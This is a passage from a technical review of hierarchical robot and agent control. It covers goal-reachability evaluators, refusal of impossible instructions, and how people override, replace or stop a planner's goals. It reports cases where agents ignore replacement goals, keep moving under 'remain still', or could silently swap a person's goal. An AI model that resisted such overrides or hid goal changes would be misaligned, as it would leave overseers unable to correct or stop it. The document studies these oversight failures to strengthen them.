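Ordinary hindsight relabelling uses only states that the agent reached in the same episode as goals, and a single short episode gives the evaluator a one-sided set of examples. Mixing in goals from other episodes adds examples of goals the agent can no longer reach. For instance, the agent might find the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. A state from the first episode, after the agent has picked up the sword, can then be paired with a goal from the second in which it has only the shield. Goals from the generator cover states that never occurred in any episode.

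### How well rejection works

Zhao and colleagues trained each version of Skipper 20 times, with different random seeds, on 50 maps of 12 by 12 squares. They tested it on 80 new maps with varying amounts of lava, where the agent started far from the monster with neither item. With the evaluator, Skipper estimated reachability much more accurately, chose unreachable goals less often and succeeded more often on the new maps. The evaluator improved LEAP in the same ways.

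The evaluator also helped Dyna, an agent that learns from imagined single steps. In that test, the agent discarded an imagined next state if the evaluator gave it less than a 5% chance of following from the current one.

This is good evidence for the method in small grids, where the researchers could calculate the true distances and check the evaluator against them, but much weaker evidence for robots. Even in the sword-and-shield world, LEAP failed so often on 12-by-12 maps that they had to test it on 8-by-8 maps. They also adapted the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent with a learned world model, but lacked the computing power to produce results. They suggest using the evaluator to reject Director's unreachable goals but did not test this.

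A larger world would also need a different test of success. In most of the grid experiments, the agent counted as reaching a goal only if its state matched the goal exactly, which almost never happens with continuous numbers. The evaluator would also need more than its 16 bins to distinguish a goal 30 steps away from an impossible one, since both now fall into the same bin.

Wrongly rejecting a goal can also do harm, because the planner may turn to a riskier alternative. The best mix of training goals differed between agents. In the sword-and-shield world, Skipper did best when the evaluator trained on past goals but not generated ones, while LEAP did best with generated goals but not past ones.

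The evaluator predicts what the current controller will do, not what is possible in principle. It might give the soup goal a low probability because the can is open or the grip is weak. Zhao's thesis argues that better estimates of reachability reduce both goal misgeneralization and capability failures. That seems right for mistakes made during training, because an evaluator trained on runs where the arm brought back beans would learn that the soup goal usually fails. But if the soup was on the left shelf in every training run, the evaluator would also have learned that the soup goal succeeds, and could approve the goal just as the controller started to misread it.

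### Refusing an instruction

A planner can also reject an instruction instead of issuing a goal. In *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the robot's planner is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with two special tokens. If the instruction seems possible, the planner produces an action token that supplies the goal vector, much as in OpenHelix. Otherwise it produces a rejection token, and the controller receives a vector of zeros, which stops the arm.

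To train the planner, the researchers collected about 14,000 instructions that the robot should refuse. Some mention a colour, shape or object that isn't in the scene. Others require a movement the arm can't make, are dangerous, or are nonsense, such as "Summon a thunderstorm inside the room".

In one example, another robot model, RoboFlamingo, was told to handle an orange block that wasn't there. It picked up a red block and put it in a cabinet, which made the next instruction, to lift the red block from the table, impossible. RationalVLA refused the first instruction and completed all the remaining tasks.

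In the main test, each sequence began with an impossible instruction that the robot should refuse, followed by five feasible tasks in unfamiliar wording. RationalVLA completed all five tasks in 20.7% of sequences. The best alternative, which used GPT-4o to screen instructions before they reached a separate controller, did so in 6.2%. But Song and colleagues also tested the systems without the impossible instruction, and comparing the averages leads to a different conclusion.

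| System | Tasks completed, no impossible instruction | Tasks completed, one impossible instruction first |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| RoboFlamingo | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o screening, then controller | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA was already 1.06 tasks ahead of the GPT-4o system when no instruction had to be refused, so nearly all of its lead probably comes from understanding unfamiliar wording. The impossible instruction lowered RationalVLA's score by 0.22 tasks and the GPT-4o system's by 0.12. The comparison is rough because the training data may have differed between the two tests.

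The results on a real robot arm follow the same pattern. When an impossible instruction came first, RationalVLA completed the next task in 80% of trials and the GPT-4o system in 8.3%. On single feasible tasks in unfamiliar wording, RationalVLA scored 85% and the GPT-4o system 16.7%. The simulated test's scores exclude the impossible instruction, so they measure how well the robot carried on afterwards, not how often it correctly refused.

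### Preferring goals with predictable results

A controller can reach some goals more reliably than others, and a planner can learn to favour the reliable ones. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) gives the example of a robot that might get through a narrow doorway but is almost certain to reach a nearby junction. Both goals are reachable, but the paper's method steers the planner towards the junction.

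S3 trains a network to predict where the robot will be when the planner issues its next goal. The network can represent several separate outcomes, such as a block that either slides into place or jams. The more these outcomes differ, the larger the penalty in the planner's reward. In symbols, S3 defines

Φ = −β · (total variance of the predicted end state)

and adds γΦ′ − Φ to the planner's reward, where Φ′ is the value for the next goal, γ is the usual discount and β sets the strength. Over a whole episode, most of these terms cancel. Srivastava and Jerath chose this form so that the penalty would guide learning without changing which policy is best, so a planner should still learn to use the doorway if it's the only way through.

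A predictable result can still miss the goal. If a robot always stops at 4 metres when the goal is 5, the variance is zero and S3 applies no penalty. If the goal is 3 metres and the robot stops at 2 metres half the time and at 4 metres the other half, the variance is 1, even though the average matches the goal. S3 therefore favours goals whose results a person could learn to predict, but the person can't necessarily take those goals literally.

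Srivastava and Jerath added their penalty to HRAC, a system by Zhang, Guo and colleagues that keeps goals nearby. They trained each method five times for five million steps.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.2% |

The large gain on Ant Fall makes sense, because a small error in pushing the block into the chasm can ruin the whole attempt. On Ant Push the methods are too close to rank. HRAC's standard error there equals its average, which can happen only if one of its five runs produced all of its successes. There is little to gain in the maze, since walking along a corridor is already fairly predictable.

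In Ant Push, an unpredictable goal can also make a later one unreachable, because a robot that pushes the block from the wrong side permanently closes off its path to the target. Srivastava and Jerath plotted where the robot ended up after receiving particular goals. Early in training, the endpoints were widely scattered and many lay in the danger zone, but by the end they formed a tight cluster outside it. The controller was improving too, so the plots don't show how much of the change came from the penalty.

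### What to do after a rejection

Rejecting a goal leaves the robot without one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent generate another goal or explore at random. Generating another makes sense if the planner has made an isolated mistake, since most of its proposals are fine. If the evaluator keeps rejecting the planner's goals, the trouble probably lies elsewhere, and a limit on attempts would stop the robot from searching forever. Random exploration is acceptable in a simulated grid but a poor choice for a robot in a kitchen.

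RationalVLA's vector of zeros is a safe default, a goal the robot can fall back on when it has no better one. Holding still works well for an arm above a table, but a two-legged robot with both feet off the ground would need to land before it could stop. A designer therefore has to choose the default for each robot and check that the controller can reach it from any state where a rejection might occur.

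The robot can also ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work by Trinh and others (2024) on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for the best action, at a cost. A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose success is worth 1, a failed attempt costs L, asking costs c, and help always leads to success. If p is the probability of succeeding alone, the robot should try by itself only when

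(1 − p)(1 + L) < c.

With c = 0.2 and no penalty for failure, the robot should try whenever p is above 80%. If failure carries a penalty of 9, perhaps because the robot would break something, p has to be above 98%. A fixed limit such as the 5% in the Dyna test would be far too low for a robot that can do damage.

A useful request for help would include the rejected goal and the current state, because the evaluator can't distinguish an impossible goal from one that is too hard for the controller. A person who sees that the only can of soup is open can choose another meal, while one who sees a sealed can on the shelf can fetch it or arrange more training for the controller. Asking matters most when a person chose the rejected goal, because if the planner silently replaced it, that person would still believe the robot was doing what they had asked.

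## Replacing the planner's goal with another

A person who learns that the only can of soup is open may want the robot to fetch the beans instead. To override the planner, that person or a program has to take four steps.

1. Notice the unwanted goal, for example by reading a position or a decoded image and comparing it with what the robot should be doing.
2. Express the desired goal in the goal space.
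3. Insert it, by passing the new vector to the controller in place of the planner's.
4. Check that the robot's behaviour changes as intended.

Even with goals in metres, a replacement goal can be wrong if the robot moves before someone enters it. Suppose HIRO's robot is at (2,1) with the goal (3,0), a displacement that leads to a dead end at (5,1). A person who wants the robot at (2,4) works out the displacement (0,3). By the time they enter it, the robot has walked to (3.5,1), so (0,3) now leads to (3.5,4). The program should therefore store the target position and subtract the robot's current position from it, which gives (−1.5,3).

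HIRO's planner also issues a new goal every ten steps. If the replacement lasts for only one cycle, the planner may send the robot back towards the dead end, so the program has to block the planner's goals until the robot arrives or the person hands control back. Checking the result requires comparing it with what the robot would have done without the replacement, because it might have gone to the new target anyway.

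In an early experiment, *Interactive Hierarchical Guidance using Language* (2021), Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues had a human expert correct the planner of an agent in a grid world of locked rooms. The planner wrote short commands such as "open the yellow door", and the controller pursued each one for ten steps. The expert watched the commands and replaced the wrong ones.

| Demonstrations used to train the planner | Four rooms: completed without help | Four rooms: corrections per episode | Six rooms: completed without help | Six rooms: corrections per episode |
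|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 5.9 | 15% | 7.7 |
| 100 | 55% | 4.85 | 30% | 6.1 |
| 500 | 90% | 1.05 | 75% | 3.85 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.5 | 90% | 1.26 |

The four-room task has four subtasks, so an average of 5.9 corrections suggests the expert often had to correct the planner more than once on the same subtask. The corrections let the agent finish its tasks, which is good evidence that the controller followed them. But the corrections were easy to express, because every command came from a small fixed grammar that the controller had trained on.

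### Goals that nobody can type

Each of Director's goals is a vector of 1,024 numbers, and no single number has a known meaning, so a person can't write a new goal by hand. Trial and error is also impractical, because even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible vectors, and most would match no real state. Mixing two good vectors can also fail, as Xiang and Liu found when they used points on a straight line between two states as subgoals.

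A person therefore needs an indirect way to produce the vector.

| Method | What the person supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Encode an example | A state or image that shows the desired outcome | The example also specifies details that don't matter, and the robot may not be able to reach it |
| Choose a stored vector | A choice from a labelled list | The list covers only what someone has recorded, and a vector may work less well in a new scene |
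| Translate from language | A sentence | The sentence may be vague, or the controller may respond to it in an unexpected way |

In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, encoding a hand-picked picture of the grasp fixed most of the robot arm's failures. An engineer could do something similar with Director by running its world model on a recording of the desired outcome. A short clip would be better than a photograph, because Director's states can include speed. But a clip of the robot holding the beans would also show the lighting and the position of everything else on the table, and the controller would get more reward for matching those too.

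### Reusing a stored code

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, tested stored vectors on a simulated four-legged robot known as the ant. They first trained a network to predict the next joint movements in recordings of ants walking to coloured squares in various orders. The recordings did not label the colour each ant was heading for.

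The researchers then froze this network and added a second one, the metacontroller, which alters the first network's activity halfway through:

e ← e + Ue,

where e is a list of 256 numbers and U is a 256-by-256 matrix. The metacontroller computes all 65,536 entries of U from a code of just eight numbers, and a learned switch determines when to change the code. The code plays the part of a goal vector, with the frozen network as the controller. Without any labels, the switch learned to change the code almost exactly when the ant in a recording turned to a new colour.

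Kobayashi and colleagues let the ant walk under random codes. They kept the runs in which it visited only one colour and saved the code that was active when it arrived. Then they placed the ant in a new layout, let it walk for 30 steps and forced a switch to a saved "go to blue" code. The share of ants that reached blue rose from 23% to 36%. In a second test, they asked for one colour straight after another in an order that never occurred in training, and success rose from 10% to 24%.

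In the recordings, ants rarely turned back from one colour to seek another, so the mid-run turns are good evidence that the code can override what the ant is already doing. The override is weak, though, since only 36% of the ants reached blue. Some of the saved codes may have been poor, because an ant can cross a blue square by accident while its code directs it somewhere else. When Kobayashi and colleagues instead used colour labels to train a separate matrix for each colour, the ant completed new, longer sequences at a high rate. This suggests that the frozen network can follow goals much better than it did with the saved codes. It would therefore help to test each saved code before relying on it.

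The best place to read a goal was not always the best place to replace it. In a grid-world version of the task, simple predictors could recover the current target from the middle of the network through to its last layer, but steering worked best near the middle, probably because the network has already turned the target into a choice of movement by the last layers.

Freezing the first network also mattered. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually chose one code at the start of the episode and kept it to the end. A person can't use a code like that to change one target and leave the rest alone.

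### When there is no goal input to use

Kobayashi and colleagues added a goal input to a network that had none, which worked because the network already represented where the ant was going. In *Searching for Goals*, the researcher found nothing comparable in the Craftax agent, a single network of about five million weights. Steering the agent's internal activity had failed, so the researcher tried changing its weights.

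The researcher retrained a copy of the agent for 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. The researcher then transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy at killing cows, crafting torches or building bridges across water.

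The study interprets these weights as reflexes that make the agent react more strongly when it sees a cow. It found no sign of a general process that plans towards whatever goal someone supplies. With a designed goal input, changing the goal takes only a new vector instead of another 50 million steps of retraining. The reflexes were also for things already useful in the game, so the method may not work for an arbitrary goal.

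The two networks differ in many ways, but their training may explain much of the contrast. The ant network was trained to predict walkers with different targets, so tracking the target improved its predictions. The Craftax agent always trained on the same reward, and its surroundings and inventory were often enough to determine its next step.

### Choosing between imagined plans

People can already read goals expressed as images. *Dream What I Can* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamCan, a system whose planner is a video model with five billion parameters. The planner takes the camera image and an instruction, and generates a series of subgoal images for a controller with 0.1 billion parameters.

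To teach the planner which images make good subgoals, Gao and colleagues picked frames from recordings that showed progress and were easy to reach from one another. They scored reachability as

R = E[γ^τ],

the average of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps needed to get from one frame to the other and γ is 0.95. A frame that always takes 10 steps to reach scores 0.60, one that takes 40 steps scores 0.13, and one that the robot never reaches scores 0.

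They then tested the controller on each pair of neighbouring subgoal images in LIBERO-Long. They placed the robot and objects as in the first image, ran the controller, and counted a success if the relevant objects ended up within 5 cm of their positions in the second. Success was close to 100%. This is encouraging for overrides that use images, but every pair came from a recorded demonstration. The test didn't cover images that require a much bigger change to the scene, which a person might supply.

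DreamCan also lets people steer the planner with language, either by changing the instruction or by keeping it and describing the kind of plan they prefer. In the second case, a vision-language model turns the description into a scoring program, which picks the best match from several generated plans. Gao and colleagues show examples of both but give no success rate.

No matter how many plans are sampled, picking among them works only if the planner sometimes proposes one that the person wants. If one plan in ten puts the blocks where the person wants them, the chance of at least one such plan among ten independent samples is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 30 samples, it is about 96%.

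Replacing the subgoal images may not be enough either, because DreamCan's controller also receives the instruction. A version trained without subgoal images completed 79.2% of LIBERO-Long trials, compared with 91.2% for the full system, so the instruction and camera view are enough to complete most trials. If a person replaced the images but left the old instruction, the controller might continue the old task. Gao and colleagues did not test such a conflict, and changing both is safer.

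### Writing the goal as a sentence

In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026) replaced the whole planner instead of a single goal. Their controllers take instructions in plain English, which a fixed text encoder turns into a vector. Any vision-language model can therefore act as the planner without further training, and in principle a person can too.

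The researchers trained one controller for each game. GPT-4o labelled half of the controller's stored play by looking at short stretches and writing an instruction that would have led to each one. Another model labelled Helix's recordings in the same way. The controller also trained on the game's reward, so it can act without an instruction.

| Planner | Minecraft (milestone score) | Atari (game score) | Pico Park (levels completed) |
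|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 809 | 30.7% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 9.9 | 862 | 63.5% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 9.7 | 880 | 68.9% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 11.1 | 878 | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 891 | 70.1% |

The planner mattered most in Pico Park, a puzzle game in which several players have to cooperate. In Atari, the controller without a planner reached about 91% of GPT-4o's score, so those scores are little evidence of whether it follows instructions.

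To measure directly how often the controller follows instructions, one of the researchers watched it attempt 200 new ones from each of three planners in each of three games. It followed between 86% and 97% of them. Most failures came from vague instructions such as "try something different". The meaning of the words also mattered during training. A controller trained with random strings as instructions scored 8.3 in Minecraft, barely better than one with no instructions.

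These results are the strongest evidence here that a controller can take goals from a source it didn't train with. But the instructions all came from planners that were trying to do well at the game, which the controller's training also favoured. The tests don't show what happens when an instruction lowers the controller's score, as an override might. Tang and colleagues list human planners as future work.

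### How long a replacement takes

A program that replaces goals only when the planner would issue a new one may have to wait. Director's planner issues a goal every eight steps, so the wait would be up to eight steps, or 0.16 seconds for the maze robot, and about half that on average. For Helix, the wait would be at most about 0.14 seconds. In a system that computes its goal once per instruction, the wait could last until the whole task ends.

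If the controller takes its goal as an input at every step, the program can insert the new vector without this wait, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with the ant. If the controller plans its actions in chunks, the program also has to discard any actions still in the queue.

Working out the replacement goal usually takes much longer. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to watch a robot and rewrite its instruction if it is doing the wrong task. The model checks after each of the first three chunks of actions and then after every fourth chunk. Each check takes about eight seconds, while the robot holds still. An arm that kept moving at 10 cm per second would travel about 80 cm during a check, compared with 1.6 cm during Director's longest wait.

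Tang and colleagues let the controller keep acting while the planner runs. New instructions arrived on average 51 steps late in Minecraft and 165 steps late in the cooking game Overcooked, or roughly 1.4 seconds and 1 second at the speeds they report. They point out that this delay never interrupts the controller's movements. That helps in normal use, but during an override the agent would keep pursuing the old goal for those steps. A person could avoid most of the delay by sending an instruction straight to the controller, which picks up new instructions at its next step.

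### Why late replacements fail

A replacement goal that arrives late may fail even if the controller receives it immediately. *DeRail* (2026) tested this by changing a robot's written instruction partway through a task, using all 90 ordered pairs of ten LIBERO tasks. At the moment of the change, the researchers discarded any actions left over from the old instruction. The table shows how often four of the five robot policies completed the new task.

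| Policy | Changed at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

In ordinary recordings, an arm that has nearly reached a bowl almost always goes on to grasp it. A policy trained on them therefore tends to grasp when it sees the gripper next to the bowl, whatever the new instruction is. *ReSteer* (2026) also found that robots often ignore a new instruction given mid-movement, even when they can do both tasks separately, and linked this to how little the training paths for different tasks overlap. Both studies changed instructions instead of goal vectors, but Kobayashi and colleagues' recordings of ants also lacked examples of turning back.

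One remedy in *DeRail* resembles the guidance method of Fang and colleagues, except that it subtracts the action for the *old* task instead of the action for no task:

a = a_new + w(a_new − a_old).

Exaggerating the difference can turn a movement that still leans towards the old object into one towards the new object, as in the earlier example with two cups. With w = 0.6, this raised π0's success rate from 6.7% to 35.4% in one set of simulated tests. A fuller version, which also steers away from other tasks whose usual paths pass nearby, reached 45.4%. On a real arm that had to switch between two blocks, the fuller version raised the number of successes from 22 to 52 out of 80 trials.

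Before giving the new instruction, RoboThink returns the robot to a familiar position by running its past commands in reverse with the gripper open. A corrected instruction alone, given after three chunks, succeeded in 7% of episodes. With the reversal, the robot completed between 91% and 100% of misheard or changed requests. However, the reversal doesn't undo effects such as spilled soup, and opening the gripper drops whatever it was holding.

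### A new goal does not stop the robot

Replacing a dangerous goal with an instruction to do nothing may not stop a robot. *DeRail* replaced the instructions for LIBERO tasks with "remain still" from the start of each episode. The policies still completed the original task in 19% to 60% of episodes, and the robot didn't necessarily stand still in the others. *DeRail* then trained a policy on "remain still". When given this instruction mid-task, the policy often kept moving the robot towards an object that was already close to its gripper.

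Removing the goal is no safer than replacing it. Tang and colleagues' controller keeps pursuing the game's reward when it has no instruction, and Wang and colleagues' Minecraft agent still killed its target in 25% of trials when given an empty goal. In HIRO, a goal of (0,0) directs the controller to stay where it is. If someone then pushed the robot aside, the controller would get more reward for walking back, even if the person was standing in the way.

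A reliable stop has to act on the controller's output. Tang and colleagues offer an optional strict mode that blocks every action unless the controller has a valid, unfinished instruction. This works whatever the controller has learned. The planner could still restart the robot by sending another instruction, so an emergency stop would also have to block new instructions from the planner.

### Obedience to unfamiliar goals

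Most successful overrides so far have used goals the controller had already encountered in some form. The ant's saved codes came from its own visits to four colours, and only the layout or the order was new. Tang and colleagues' training instructions describe the controller's own play, so behaviour it never produced has no label.

Gao and colleagues went somewhat further with a real two-armed robot that packs objects into a box. They trained DreamCan on 110 combinations of objects and tested it on the other 95 possible combinations, all made up of objects the robot had packed before. DreamCan succeeded in 65% of 20 trials, compared with 20% for a version whose subgoals were evenly spaced in time.

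A controller that follows every familiar goal in testing may still fail to follow an unfamiliar one. If it follows all 200 goals in a test, then by a standard rule of thumb we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/200, or 1.5%. But that limit applies only to goals drawn from the same distribution as the test goals. In an emergency, a person may well need to give it a different kind of goal, such as backing away from an object that the robot has always picked up.

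A stricter test would ask for outcomes that the controller can physically produce but never pursued in training, in situations where the scene or the reward favours something else. For the ant, the researchers could use recordings in which green is never the target, then ask for green when the ant is one step from blue. Stored codes would be of little use, because the recordings would contain no deliberate visits to green to copy a code from. A sentence or an image could still express the goal, and the test would show whether the ant turns away from blue.
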